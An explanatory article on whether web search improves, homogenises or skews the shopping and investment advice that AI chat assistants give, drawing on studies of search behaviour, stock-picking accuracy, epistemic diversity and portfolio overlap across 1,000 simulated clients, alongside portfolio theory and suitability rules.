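# How web search changes the advice that language models give

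## How an assistant gives advice with and without web search

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large collections of text, and people ask them what to buy, where to eat and how to invest. A model can answer from its training knowledge, which is what it can say from training alone (research papers often call this "parametric knowledge"), or it can search the web first and use the results in its answer. A standalone model has no search or other tools, while a search-enabled assistant can query the web and read the results. A system that searches as one of several steps, and also compares offers or places an order, is usually called an agentic deployment.

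A language model's training knowledge ends at a cutoff date. For this reason, early consumer chatbots were often out of date until companies added search, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*. OpenAI launched search in ChatGPT on 31 October 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). When it added shopping features the following April, it counted more than a billion web searches in the preceding week, according to TechRound. Search now comes with every ChatGPT plan and is also available to people who have not signed in, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

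Assistants that can search the web don't always do so. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched the web for about 6% of prompts over the whole period of the logs, but the share rose over time. Shopping was among the topics that most often led to a search.

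Product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations, according to a 2025 measurement cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). Users were then sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, so if the 2% also held for messages, some 50 million a day would have involved such recommendations. The marketing company Profound estimates that 19.2% of conversations were "commercial" by mid-2026, but its category is much broader, so the two figures do not show a tenfold rise. Another sign of growth is that AI traffic to American retail sites on Cyber Monday was up 91% on the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

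### One request, two routes

Suppose a woman asks, "Which phone should I buy?" She adds that she is 74, her hands shake, she can spend £300, she mainly wants to video call her family, and the mobile signal at her home is poor.

A standalone model has only her message and what it learned in training. It can infer that she needs large controls, a decent front camera and the ability to make calls over Wi-Fi. It cannot recommend a phone that came out after its cutoff, and the prices it gives may be a year or more old. Reviews and advertising that were on the web before the cutoff may also have biased what it learned about phones.

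In most chatbots, the model decides whether a request calls for a search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that Claude looks up current prices and products that might have changed, among other things, but answers directly when asked for established facts or brainstorming. Developers can also make search required. OpenAI's *Using tools* describes a setting that controls this, and one of the company's older search interfaces retrieves pages before every reply.

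When models can choose whether to search the web, some search far more often than others. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their APIs, the programming access that researchers usually test instead of the public website or app. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Some of the difference comes from the standing instructions that a company gives its model, although the model itself mattered more when the instructions of two OpenAI models were swapped. o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's, while GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 to 169 under o4-mini's.

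If the model wrongly decides not to search, its whole answer can be wrong. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o with optional search looked up only 19 of 100 queries that were trending on Google that day. When asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it answered that he was alive. The woman with the phone question can avoid this risk by switching search on by hand in ChatGPT, but she would have to know that it matters.

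Next, the model turns the conversation into a search query. In the donated logs, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The woman's message might be shortened to "best phone for seniors 2026". A short query loses nothing in Anthropic's worked example, a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, because the answer is the same for everybody. But the right phone for the woman depends on her budget, her tremor and the weak signal, and a search engine cannot rank pages by details it never receives.

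Rewriting can also add details that the user did not type. In OpenAI's example, if someone has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into the query "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The shopping mode in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) also asks the user clarifying questions. Assistants tend to search more than once. The median in the logs was two queries per prompt on Claude and four on Grok, and later queries named more specific dates, places and things. On Grok especially, some of the new words came from pages that earlier queries had returned, so a phone that does well in the first results can become the subject of the next search.

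The pages an assistant retrieves depend on its search engine. ChatGPT received 43 page addresses per prompt on average and DeepSeek 14. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok, but Amani and colleagues found neither in Claude's. Nobody wrote any of these pages for a woman of 74 with a tremor. A magazine's list of the year's best phones is for general readers, often those who care about cameras and processors, and a manufacturer's page is for anyone who might buy. Shopping answers also use information from merchants, who send ChatGPT their product feeds and promotions, as OpenAI explains in its account of product discovery. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states, however, that product results are not advertisements and that advertisements appear separately.

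The model then reads part of what it has received. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page or search for a passage within it, and OpenAI's developer guide describes a standard limit on how much search material the tool returns. Newer Claude models can write and run code that filters the results before they enter the context window, which is the text available to the model as it writes. This filtering removes a lot of irrelevant text, but it could also remove a paragraph about button size if the model interprets the question as being about value for money.

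Finally, the model writes an answer. It can still use the woman's details, although they were left out of the query, because they remain in the conversation. A model that has retrieved five general lists of good phones can rule out those that cost more than £300 and prefer those that are easy to hold. How reliably models do this is one of the main points in dispute.

Assistants also use knowledge from training when they search the web. OpenAI says that ChatGPT selects products partly by considering responses the model generated before it looked at any new search results. Amani and colleagues tried to trace where answers come from by splitting them into single claims and having a language model check each one against the retrieved pages. The adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the assistant had retrieved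 but not cited. At least 15% to 20% matched no retrieved page and probably came from training. A user who follows every link will therefore see only part of what the recommendation was based on.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

If the woman asks once with search off and once with search on, and the assistant recommends a different phone each time, search may not be the cause. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated the same request. Answers also differ between assistants. When asked which phone has the best camera, Google's AI Overview favoured the Oppo Find X9 Ultra and ChatGPT favoured the iPhone 17 Pro Max. A difference can be attributed to search only if it is larger than the rerun baseline, which is how much answers vary when the same request is repeated.

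*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses such a baseline in an experiment on financial advice for 800 households. The experiment changed only each household's answer to a question about its risk tolerance. This moved the recommended share of stocks by an average of 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model. For the baseline, asking a model the identical question twice moved the share by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the movement came from the changed answer rather than chance.

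Search could change every recommendation and leave the variety among users as it was, or it could send a thousand users with different needs to the same three phones. The second outcome is called convergence, and observing it requires comparing the answers given to at least two people. The same word can also describe answers to repeated requests, or rival assistants, growing more alike, so writers always need to specify what is converging. Convergence is not necessarily a fault. Axios points out that people who ask what time a store closes all want the same correct answer. Similarly, if one cheap phone with large buttons suits most older buyers, a good adviser will recommend it repeatedly.

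Showing that answers fit the person less is harder, because it requires a standard for which facts ought to matter. Tailoring is the degree to which advice changes, for good reason, with the circumstances of the person who asks. For example, the recommendation should depend on the woman's tremor but not on her surname. Researchers can measure input sensitivity, which is how much the output depends on each fact, without deciding what counts as a good reason, but high sensitivity may be a bad sign. Among the households whose risk answer changed, the recommended stock share shifted by 24 to 35 percentage points. For each step on the risk scale, the models' recommendations changed 1.9 to 2.7 times as much as households' actual holdings did. *Same Person, Different Advice* treats that comparison as weak, since households are slow to adjust their investments and some of the gap may be good advice.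 Still, it shows how advice could respond too strongly to a person's circumstances.

### Measuring overlap and concentration

The usual measure of likeness is overlap, or Jaccard similarity. For two lists of products A and B, it divides the number of products on both lists by the number of different products on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two answers each name three phones and have two in common, they name four different phones in total, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

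Investment portfolios need a version that takes account of amounts, because two clients can hold the same funds in very different proportions. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, use the weighted form in their experiment on investment advice. For each asset i, one takes the smaller of the two clients' portfolio shares and adds these up, then does the same with the larger, and divides the first total by the second:

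J(p, q) = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) / Σ max(pᵢ, qᵢ)

For example, client A has 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and client B has 20% in shares, 40% in bonds and 40% in savings.

| Asset | Client A | Client B | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bonds | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The weighted overlap is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. Plain overlap, which ignores the amounts, would be 2/3, or 0.67.

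The concentration index describes one portfolio at a time. Its full name is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, and it is the sum of the squared portfolio shares:

HHI(p) = Σ pᵢ²

Client A scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and client B scores 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.36. A lower score means a more diversified portfolio. A portfolio with everything in one asset scores 1, and one spread evenly over the 20 products on Ross and Lo's menu scores 0.05.

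The two measures can seem to conflict. Suppose an assistant now gives both clients a portfolio of 40% shares, 40% bonds and 20% savings. Client A's index falls from 0.52 to 0.36 and client B's stays at 0.36, so the advice is better diversified for A and no less diversified for B. But the overlap between the clients rises from 0.43 to 1, because their portfolios are now identical.

Neither number measures how well a portfolio suits the client. Suppose A is 30 with a steady job and B is about to retire, so that the original portfolios suit them reasonably well. If the assistant swapped the two portfolios, the overlap would still be 0.43 and the indices would still be 0.52 and 0.36. Low overlap is therefore equally consistent with good tailoring and with advice that differs for no good reason.

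### Three views of what search does

One view is that search improves advice, because it gives the model current products, prices and facts to apply to the person's case. Another is that search makes advice less personal, because the retrieved pages push the model toward recommending the same current products to people with different needs. A third is that search lets companies influence advice, because a company that buys or engineers a prominent place on the web can also gain a place in the answer.

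## The case that search improves advice

Advice goes out of date. The savings account that paid the most interest last spring may pay much less today, and a standalone model has no access to this week's rates. If the best phone for the woman in the earlier example has fallen from £350 to £280 since the model's training ended, the model might rule it out as too expensive.

A search-enabled assistant can look up a phone's current price and check it against the woman's £300 budget. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT's shopping mode, a version of GPT-5 mini, to read trusted sites and combine information from many of them. The company measures the model's accuracy as the percentage of recommended products that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. If the woman's only requirement were her budget and four of five recommended phones were within it, the answer would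 score 80%. The measure covers only the requirements a user states, so a phone could meet all of them and still be hard to hold.

Search can change a recommendation without improving it. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) cautions that researchers need to check the facts about a product and whether it was on sale at the time before treating a changed preference as a correction. Stock tips are easier to judge because anyone can compare them with later prices.

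### Current facts in stock recommendations

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) made that comparison for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity which Spanish shares would beat the market over the next month. Each assistant scored all 35 companies in the country's main index, the IBEX 35, from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the five shares with the highest scores and betting against the five with the lowest.

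The study used three kinds of request. The simple request resembled what an ordinary investor might type, and the assistant could choose its own method. The structured request listed twelve weighted measures, such as the ratio of share price to earnings, and included an instruction to use the most recent data. In the supervised version, a person reviewed the answer to the structured request and made the assistant correct its mistakes, including its use of old data.

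Although the assistants could browse the web, they repeatedly used outdated or wrong figures. In one answer, an assistant combined a company's 2025 earnings with its 2024 share price. In another, it used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data, and in a third, it assessed Amadeus IT Group using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire AG. One assistant consulted dozens of sources for one request and only two for a similar one. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates, but they found that newer versions made fewer mistakes. The same kinds of mistake still occurred in January 2026.

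Better searching would not have prevented every failure. Some answers treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, when it can mean that a share is cheap, and others got the arithmetic wrong. But good retrieval should fix the outdated figures, and the researchers tested a version of this. They uploaded the official filings each company had made in the previous month, asked for a score based on them, and averaged it with the original score.

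The table gives the average monthly return above the index and the share of companies for which the assistants correctly predicted whether the company would beat it.

| Request | Return without filings | Return with filings | Accuracy without filings | Accuracy with filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35% | 1.0% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| Structured | 2.2% | 1.7% | 57.9% | 58.9% |
| Supervised | 3.0% | 2.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% |

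Filings clearly helped with the simple request. The free version of Gemini could not read attachments when the experiment began, so the results with filings cover only three assistants. Those three averaged 0.16% a month without filings, and the gain is even larger when only they are compared.

With the structured and supervised requests, returns fell when the researchers added filings. They attribute the drop to DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents to the end. Without DeepSeek, the average return across the three kinds of request rose from 1.7% to 2.5%. But ten months is a short test of an investment strategy, and the 0.35% return from the simple request was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

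The experiment did not test the assistants with web search switched off, so it cannot measure what search adds. It does suggest that good documents help people who ask simple questions, who are probably also the least likely to find and upload a filing themselves. Perplexity, an assistant built around search, had the highest average accuracy of the four at 58.9%. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk think its design is the reason, though it differs from its rivals in other ways.

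### Faster answers and unnoticed errors

People also save time when an assistant answers a question directly instead of giving them links to read. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 90 people in the United States, who had to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five rounds, they compared two SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a conventional search engine, which returned links, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

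The researchers call the second tool "LLM-based search", but it did not retrieve any web pages. When they ran the experiment in spring 2023, no company offered an AI search product through an API. The experiment therefore compares an old standalone model with ordinary web search.

People with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, against 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. They asked fewer but more complex questions, often naming both cars and both measurements at once. They also enjoyed the task more, rating the experience 4.4 out of 5 against 3.1. In the first four rounds, they chose correctly 95% of the time, against 92% for the search engine group, a difference that could easily be chance.

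For the fifth round, the researchers chose a car that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task required the space with the seats folded down. Only 47% of the people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

Most of the people who chose wrongly never checked the answer they were given. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked only one question in that round, and 23 of them followed a wrong answer. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all chose correctly, because the model gave the right figures when they asked in smaller steps. Nobody who had received a wrong answer asked again. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable, so people with the AI tool seem not to have noticed the errors.

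This result supports search because the model's mistake came from its training knowledge, and people who read web pages avoided it. An assistant that had retrieved the manufacturer's specifications would probably have avoided it too. In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues put the correct measurements into the model's hidden instructions for most questions, much as retrieval would. The model's answers to those questions were largely accurate.

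The researchers left the measurements out of the first question in the final round to test whether a warning would help. One group saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a second group also saw the more certain figures in green. Among people who saw no colours, 26% chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy improved mainly because more people asked a follow-up question.

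Search-enabled assistants make different mistakes, such as reading the wrong row of a table, and people may trust these mistakes just as readily. Links to sources could help, and some participants complained that the AI tool had none. But a link helps only if people open it and the page supports the claim, and Amani and colleagues found that cited pages often don't.

### A wider range of answers

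Search could also make advice more varied, because standalone models tend to repeat the best-known examples. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. When asked to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on the matching Wikipedia list, and they named Einstein most often. They could name many more when asked for alternatives. If models treat products the same way, someone who asks for one good phone will usually hear about a famous brand.

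A 2025 study tested whether retrieval increases epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers. It covered 27 models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OpenAI GPT families, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. The 155 topics included people and events from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the fall of the Berlin Wall, and general subjects such as democracy and plastic waste. The models answered 200 differently worded prompts on each topic, both with and without retrieved documents. This produced about 1.7 million responses, which a language model split into 70 million individual claims.

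To count how many of these claims were different, the researchers compared each one with the six most similar earlier claims and treated two as the same only if each implied the other. They required this because two sentences can be worded similarly and still contradict each other. For example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one that denies it score 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity.

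They then calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity of the claims, which depends on how many different claims there are and how evenly the answers are spread among them. If pᵢ is the share of all statements that make claim i, the formula is:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one claim accounts for 97% of the statements and three others for 1% each, the diversity is only 1.2, because a reader would nearly always see the same claim.

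The researchers also applied the same method to ordinary search, using up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. Estimated diversity averaged about 940 for the models' training knowledge, 1,600 for the same models with retrieval and 3,110 for the search results. Retrieval raised diversity by about 70%, but people who read the web pages themselves would still have seen a much wider range of claims.

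This gap is narrowing. Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5, the most diverse model, reached 2,621. But larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise and repeat more of their training text. Making models bigger may therefore not widen the range of answers, which is one reason to expect retrieval to remain useful.

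The benefit depends on what the system retrieves. Retrieval helped most on topics where the search results were diverse (the correlation across countries was 0.73). It helped more on topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than on those about the other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States. They also warn that the gain could disappear if AI-generated text comes to dominate the web, since models would then retrieve pages that repeat what other models have written. They recommend limiting the amount of such text in retrieval collections.

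These findings may not carry over to shopping or investment. People write about democracy from many points of view, but ten magazines that review this year's phones may all praise the same three. False claims also increase the measured variety, as long as they differ from one another. The study measures variety across hundreds of answers, but someone choosing a phone usually reads only one. Still, it is good evidence that retrieval does not always make answers more alike.

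### When the same advice is right for different people

Variety is useful only when a question has more than one good answer. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish questions with a fixed set of correct answers, such as who won the 2025 Nobel Prizes, from questions that leave something open. "Recommend me a good book" has many good answers because it leaves out the reader's age, interests and language. Each detail the reader adds should shorten the list, though several good books may remain.

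The best-known argument for giving different investors the same advice comes from the economist James Tobin. *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (Tobin, 1958) showed that bold and cautious investors can both do best with the same mix of risky assets. They should differ only in how much they keep in cash, the safe asset. Tobin analysed cash, bonds and similar assets, but textbooks now apply the result to shares as well. It is called two-fund separation because everybody needs only two funds, the safe one and the risky mix.

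The reasoning takes a few lines. Let r be the certain return on cash, m the expected return on a risky mix and s its risk, measured as the standard deviation of its returns. An investor who puts a share y of her money into the mix and the rest into cash can expect:

return = r + y(m − r)

risk = y × s

Her extra return per unit of risk is therefore (m − r)/s, whatever y is. Everyone who dislikes risk should look for the mix that maximizes this ratio, and because the ratio doesn't depend on y, the same mix is best for all of them. Each investor then chooses y to suit her own appetite for risk.

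Campbell (2000), in *Strategic Asset Allocation*, illustrates the result with two clients. The bold one holds 80% shares and 20% bonds. The cautious one holds 50% cash, 40% shares and 10% bonds, so her ratio of shares to bonds is also four to one. To add some invented returns, suppose cash pays 2% and the risky mix has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 12%.

| | Bold client | Cautious client |
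|---|---|---|
| Shares | 80% | 40% |
| Bonds | 20% | 10% |
| Cash | 0% | 50% |
| Expected return | 6% | 4% |
| Risk (standard deviation) | 12% | 6% |

Both clients earn one percentage point above the cash rate for every three points of risk. The cautious client would earn less for the same risk if an adviser gave her a mix with a lower ratio.

The example also shows how a measure of overlap can mislead. The weighted overlap between the two portfolios is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, which suggests a large difference, but the overlap between their risky parts, without the cash, is 1. An assistant that recommends the same two funds to both clients may therefore be giving excellent advice, if it varies the amount of cash.

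*An Asset Allocation Puzzle* (Canner, Mankiw and Weil, 1994) found that human advisers did not follow this rule. It compared recommendations from the fund company Fidelity, a book promoted by the broker Merrill Lynch, the journalist Jane Bryant Quinn and *The New York Times*. All four recommended more bonds relative to shares for cautious investors than for bold ones. Using American returns from 1926 to 1992, the paper calculated that everyone should have held about one dollar of bonds for every three dollars of shares. It looked for a rational explanation of the advisers' pattern and found none, and the version published in 1997 also calls the possible explanations unsatisfactory. If the three economists are right, some of the tailoring by human advisers has no good reason behind it, although the 1994 paper estimates that it costs investors little.

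Other economists have defended the advisers. Shalit and Yitzhaki, in a comment also titled *An Asset Allocation Puzzle*, argue that the typical advice can be rational for people who dislike risk. Campbell argues that cash is safe for a year but not for someone saving for retirement, who has to reinvest it many times at unknown future interest rates. A long-term bond whose payments rise with inflation gives such a person a more predictable income, so cautious long-term investors have good reason to hold more bonds, as the advisers recommended.

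Tobin's result also leaves out many of the differences between clients, including their income. Campbell explains that a secure salary resembles a large holding of safe assets, so a young client who has one can usually put more of her savings into the risky mix. An executive whose pay rises and falls with the stock market should put in less. These adjustments change the amount of cash and can leave the risky mix unchanged, but a bank employee might also want fewer bank shares than other people, which would change the mix.

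Debt can matter even more. A client who owes money on a credit card at 25% interest should normally repay it before buying either fund, because repayment earns a guaranteed 25%. A client who wants more risk than the mix offers would, in theory, borrow at the safe rate to buy more of it. Campbell points out that most households cannot do that, so she may have to hold more shares and fewer bonds instead.

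Tobin showed that the effect of a tax depends on its design. If the government takes half of all interest and gains but also bears half of all losses, it halves both the return and the risk of an investment. The investor can restore his old position by holding twice as much. If the tax falls only on interest and gives no relief for losses, he should hold less. The best mix of shares and bonds can also differ between clients who pay different tax rates on dividends and interest.

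Finally, some people will need their money soon. A client who has to replace her roof next year should keep the cost in cash, even if she is comfortable with risk. Suitability rules require human advisers to ask about such needs and circumstances before they recommend an investment. An assistant that recommends the same funds to everyone can cite Tobin to justify this only if it also asks first, and changes the cash share or the mix of funds when a client's circumstances require it.

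## The case that search makes advice less personal

A search engine returns much the same market reports and product reviews to everyone who asks a similar question. If an assistant relies heavily on those pages, people with different needs may get the same advice. Ross and Lo tested this in April 2026 by asking four OpenAI models to build investment portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, with and without web search. Search made the portfolios better diversified, but with search, three of the four models gave different clients more similar portfolios.

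Whether that is a loss depends on what the clients needed. Ross and Lo base their standard on the suitability rules for human advisers, which require more than matching a portfolio to the client's willingness to take risks.

### Willingness and capacity

Suppose two clients describe themselves as aggressive investors. One is 35, has a secure job and no debts, and will not touch the money for 30 years. The other is 62, owes $40,000 and plans to start living on her savings next year. A market crash would barely affect the first client's life, but the second might have to sell at a loss to pay her bills. An adviser who put both of them mostly in shares would respect their wishes but ignore the second client's capacity for risk, which is how much she can afford to lose.

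FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, has a suitability rule that covers both a customer's ability to bear losses and their willingness to do so. Brokers must consider a customer's age, tax status, other investments, time horizon and need for ready cash, among other things. FINRA's guidance describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. The rule's main exception is for recommendations covered by a separate federal rule, Regulation Best Interest.

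Human advisers often look only at a customer's willingness to take risk. The Financial Services Authority's *Assessing suitability* (2011) reviewed 366 cases in which British firms had given customers unsuitable investment advice or made unsuitable investments for them. In 199 of these, the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk. The sample leaned toward riskier firms, so it cannot show how common bad advice was. The regulator found that most advisers considered attitude to risk, but many neglected capacity for loss, and some failed to ask whether the customer should repay debt first. Nine of the eleven risk-profiling tools it examined could produce flawed results, in some cases because they gave too much weight to particular answers.

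The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, warns firms against taking a client's description of herself at face value. Under its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), which also apply to automated advice, firms should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, not just whether she feels comfortable with risk. If her answers conflict, for example because she has little experience but an aggressive attitude to risk, the firm should contact her to resolve the conflict.

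None of these rules forbids giving two clients the same portfolio. *Assessing suitability*, from the FCA, Britain's current regulator, allows firms to use standard investment packages but warns them not to "shoehorn" clients into them. The FCA has since proposed simpler rules that would require advisers to consider "sufficient" information. A shared portfolio, or the shared mix of risky assets that Tobin's theory recommends, can meet this standard if the adviser has checked that it suits each client.

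### One thousand clients and twenty products

Ross and Lo gave each invented client an age from 25 to 75, an income from $15,000 to $920,000, and amounts of savings and debt. The profiles also covered dependents, education, marital status, investment experience, investment timeline and one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive.

They chose the values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each characteristic into equal slices, draws from every slice, and combines the draws at random. The sample then covers the whole range of ages and incomes, and age and income are almost unrelated (the correlations between the main financial variables were all below 0.07). If older clients get fewer shares, it cannot be because they are also richer. But the method can produce very unusual people, such as a 75-year-old who wants to invest for more than 30 years.

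The models had to choose from a list of 20 products, including a high-yield savings account, long-term Treasury bonds, S&P 500 index funds, growth stocks, cryptocurrency and a 529 plan (an American account for college savings). The list named no particular fund, bank or company.

The model's instructions were to act as an experienced financial adviser, choose products, divide the money in percentages that add up to 100, and explain how the client's profile shaped the decision. In the search version, the model also had to look up current interest rates and economic conditions, and recent market performance, before giving advice.

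The four models were GPT-4o and three versions of the newer GPT-5.4, including the smaller Nano and Mini. Ross and Lo calculated the concentration index for each portfolio and the weighted overlap for every pair of clients. With 1,000 clients, there were 499,500 pairs per model and condition. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Concentration without search | Change with search | Overlap without search | Change with search |
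|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.38 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.36 | +0.07 |

A portfolio split evenly among n products has a concentration index of 1/n. GPT-4o's portfolios averaged 0.19 without search, equivalent to about five equal holdings, and 0.13 with search, equivalent to close to eight. GPT-5.4's average was equivalent to about six equal holdings both with and without search.

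The overlap figures are easier to interpret as shares of money. Let s be the percentage of their money that two clients hold in the same products, written as a fraction. This is the total of the smaller shares in the overlap formula. Each portfolio adds up to 1, so the smaller and larger shares together add up to 2, and the larger ones alone add up to 2 − s. Therefore:

J = s / (2 − s), or s = 2J / (1 + J)

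On average, two clients of GPT-5.4 Nano had roughly 50% of their money in the same holdings without search and about 59% with it. The overlap rose from about 53% to 60% for GPT-5.4 and from 55% to 59% for Mini, but stayed at about 41% for GPT-4o. These percentages are approximate because they are converted from averages.

The increase is moderate, and clients still held about 40% of their money in different products. But Ross and Lo treat an effect size above 0.2 as practically meaningful, and the three increases in overlap had effect sizes from 0.55 to 1.76. Statistical significance is less informative here, because with so many comparisons even GPT-4o's change, which rounds to zero, was statistically significant. Some of the extra overlap may come from spreading money over more of the same 20 products.

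The result for GPT-4o is less certain than it appears in the table. Ross and Lo presented a workshop version of the study on 27 April 2026, which tested only this model and reported that tools did make its recommendations more alike. GPT-4o's recommendations therefore seem to have converged in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The workshop abstract refers to "agentic tool use" in general, so the tools or instructions may have differed from those in the longer paper.

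### Which facts shaped the portfolios

Because overlap does not show which facts about a client a language model used, Ross and Lo trained a much simpler statistical model to imitate each language model's decisions. They grouped the 20 products into seven asset classes, such as shares, bonds and cash, and tried to use the facts in a client's profile to predict the percentage the language model would allocate to each class.

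This kind of imitation is called a surrogate model, and Ross and Lo tried two types. Ridge regression weights each fact about the client and adds up the results, while keeping the weights from growing too large. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts clients by a series of questions, such as whether their risk tolerance is aggressive and whether they are over 50. Ross and Lo used whichever type better predicted the portfolios of clients left out of the fitting.

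R² is the share of the variation between clients that the surrogate explains. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than guessing the average for everyone. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares without search, R² was 0.88, so a simple rule reproduced most of what the language model did.

The next step was to see how many facts that rule needed. The surrogate gives each fact a level of importance, and Ross and Lo scaled these so that they add up to 1. They then squared and added them, just as the concentration index does with portfolio shares:

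FC = Σ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the importance of fact j, and FC stands for feature concentration. If risk tolerance has 80% of the importance and age and income have 10% each, FC is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. FC is 0.1 if ten facts matter equally, and 1 if the model uses only one fact.

Ross and Lo call it heuristic collapse when a few facts dominate a decision that should depend on many. A high R² together with a high FC indicates it. If R² is low, the surrogate has failed to imitate the model, so its FC is unreliable. Without search, GPT-4o's shares had an FC of 0.78, almost all of it from risk tolerance.

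The next table shows how much weight the most important fact had in three asset classes, without and with search. For shares, this fact was always risk tolerance. For tax-advantaged accounts, it was whether the client had an education goal. For cash, it was risk tolerance in every model except GPT-5.4, which relied most on the client's liquid assets (money available quickly).

| Model | Shares | Cash and savings | Tax-advantaged accounts |
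|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% → 80.8% | 82.4% → 42.1% | 83.8% → 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% → 61.8% | 36.5% → 31.7% | 44.7% → 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% → 62.5% | 22.9% → 26.6% | 70.2% → 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% → 51.1% | 29.8% → 47.7% | 72.5% → 61.4% |

With search, the models often relied less on a single fact, most clearly in GPT-4o's allocation to cash. According to the paper's main text, search raised feature concentration (FC) for GPT-4o's allocation to shares by 16%, but this is inconsistent with the figures in its appendix. With search, risk tolerance has 80.8% of the weight, so FC can be at most 0.808² + 0.192² = 0.69, below the 0.78 measured without search. A fall of 16% would fit the figures, so the plus sign is probably a mistake.

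Advice that depends heavily on one fact is sometimes good. Ross and Lo count tax-advantaged accounts among the clearest cases of heuristic collapse, but the decision to use a college savings plan should depend mainly on whether someone will go to college. When GPT-5.4 searched, its cash allocation depended more on a single fact, the client's liquid assets. Those assets are part of her capacity for risk, so the change may have made the advice more suitable.

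The stronger complaint is about advice on shares, where all four models gave risk tolerance more than half of the weight. Ross and Lo argue that reasonable advisers could disagree about the exact percentages, but that no good rule would depend mainly on how much risk a client says she can tolerate. People tend to overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. In the American survey used in *Same Person, Different Advice*, 41% of households gave a different answer to the same risk question two years later.

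An earlier audit of 32 models by Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance and, according to Ross and Lo, treated it as broadly appropriate because modern portfolio theory also gives risk preferences a central role. The label "aggressive" is also ambiguous. If risk tolerance includes the ability to take risk as well as the willingness, as in FINRA's guidance, a model might treat the label as an adviser's completed assessment, and it would then be reasonable to give it a lot of weight. But the profiles also listed debts, savings and timelines, and a careful adviser would notice when these contradicted the label.

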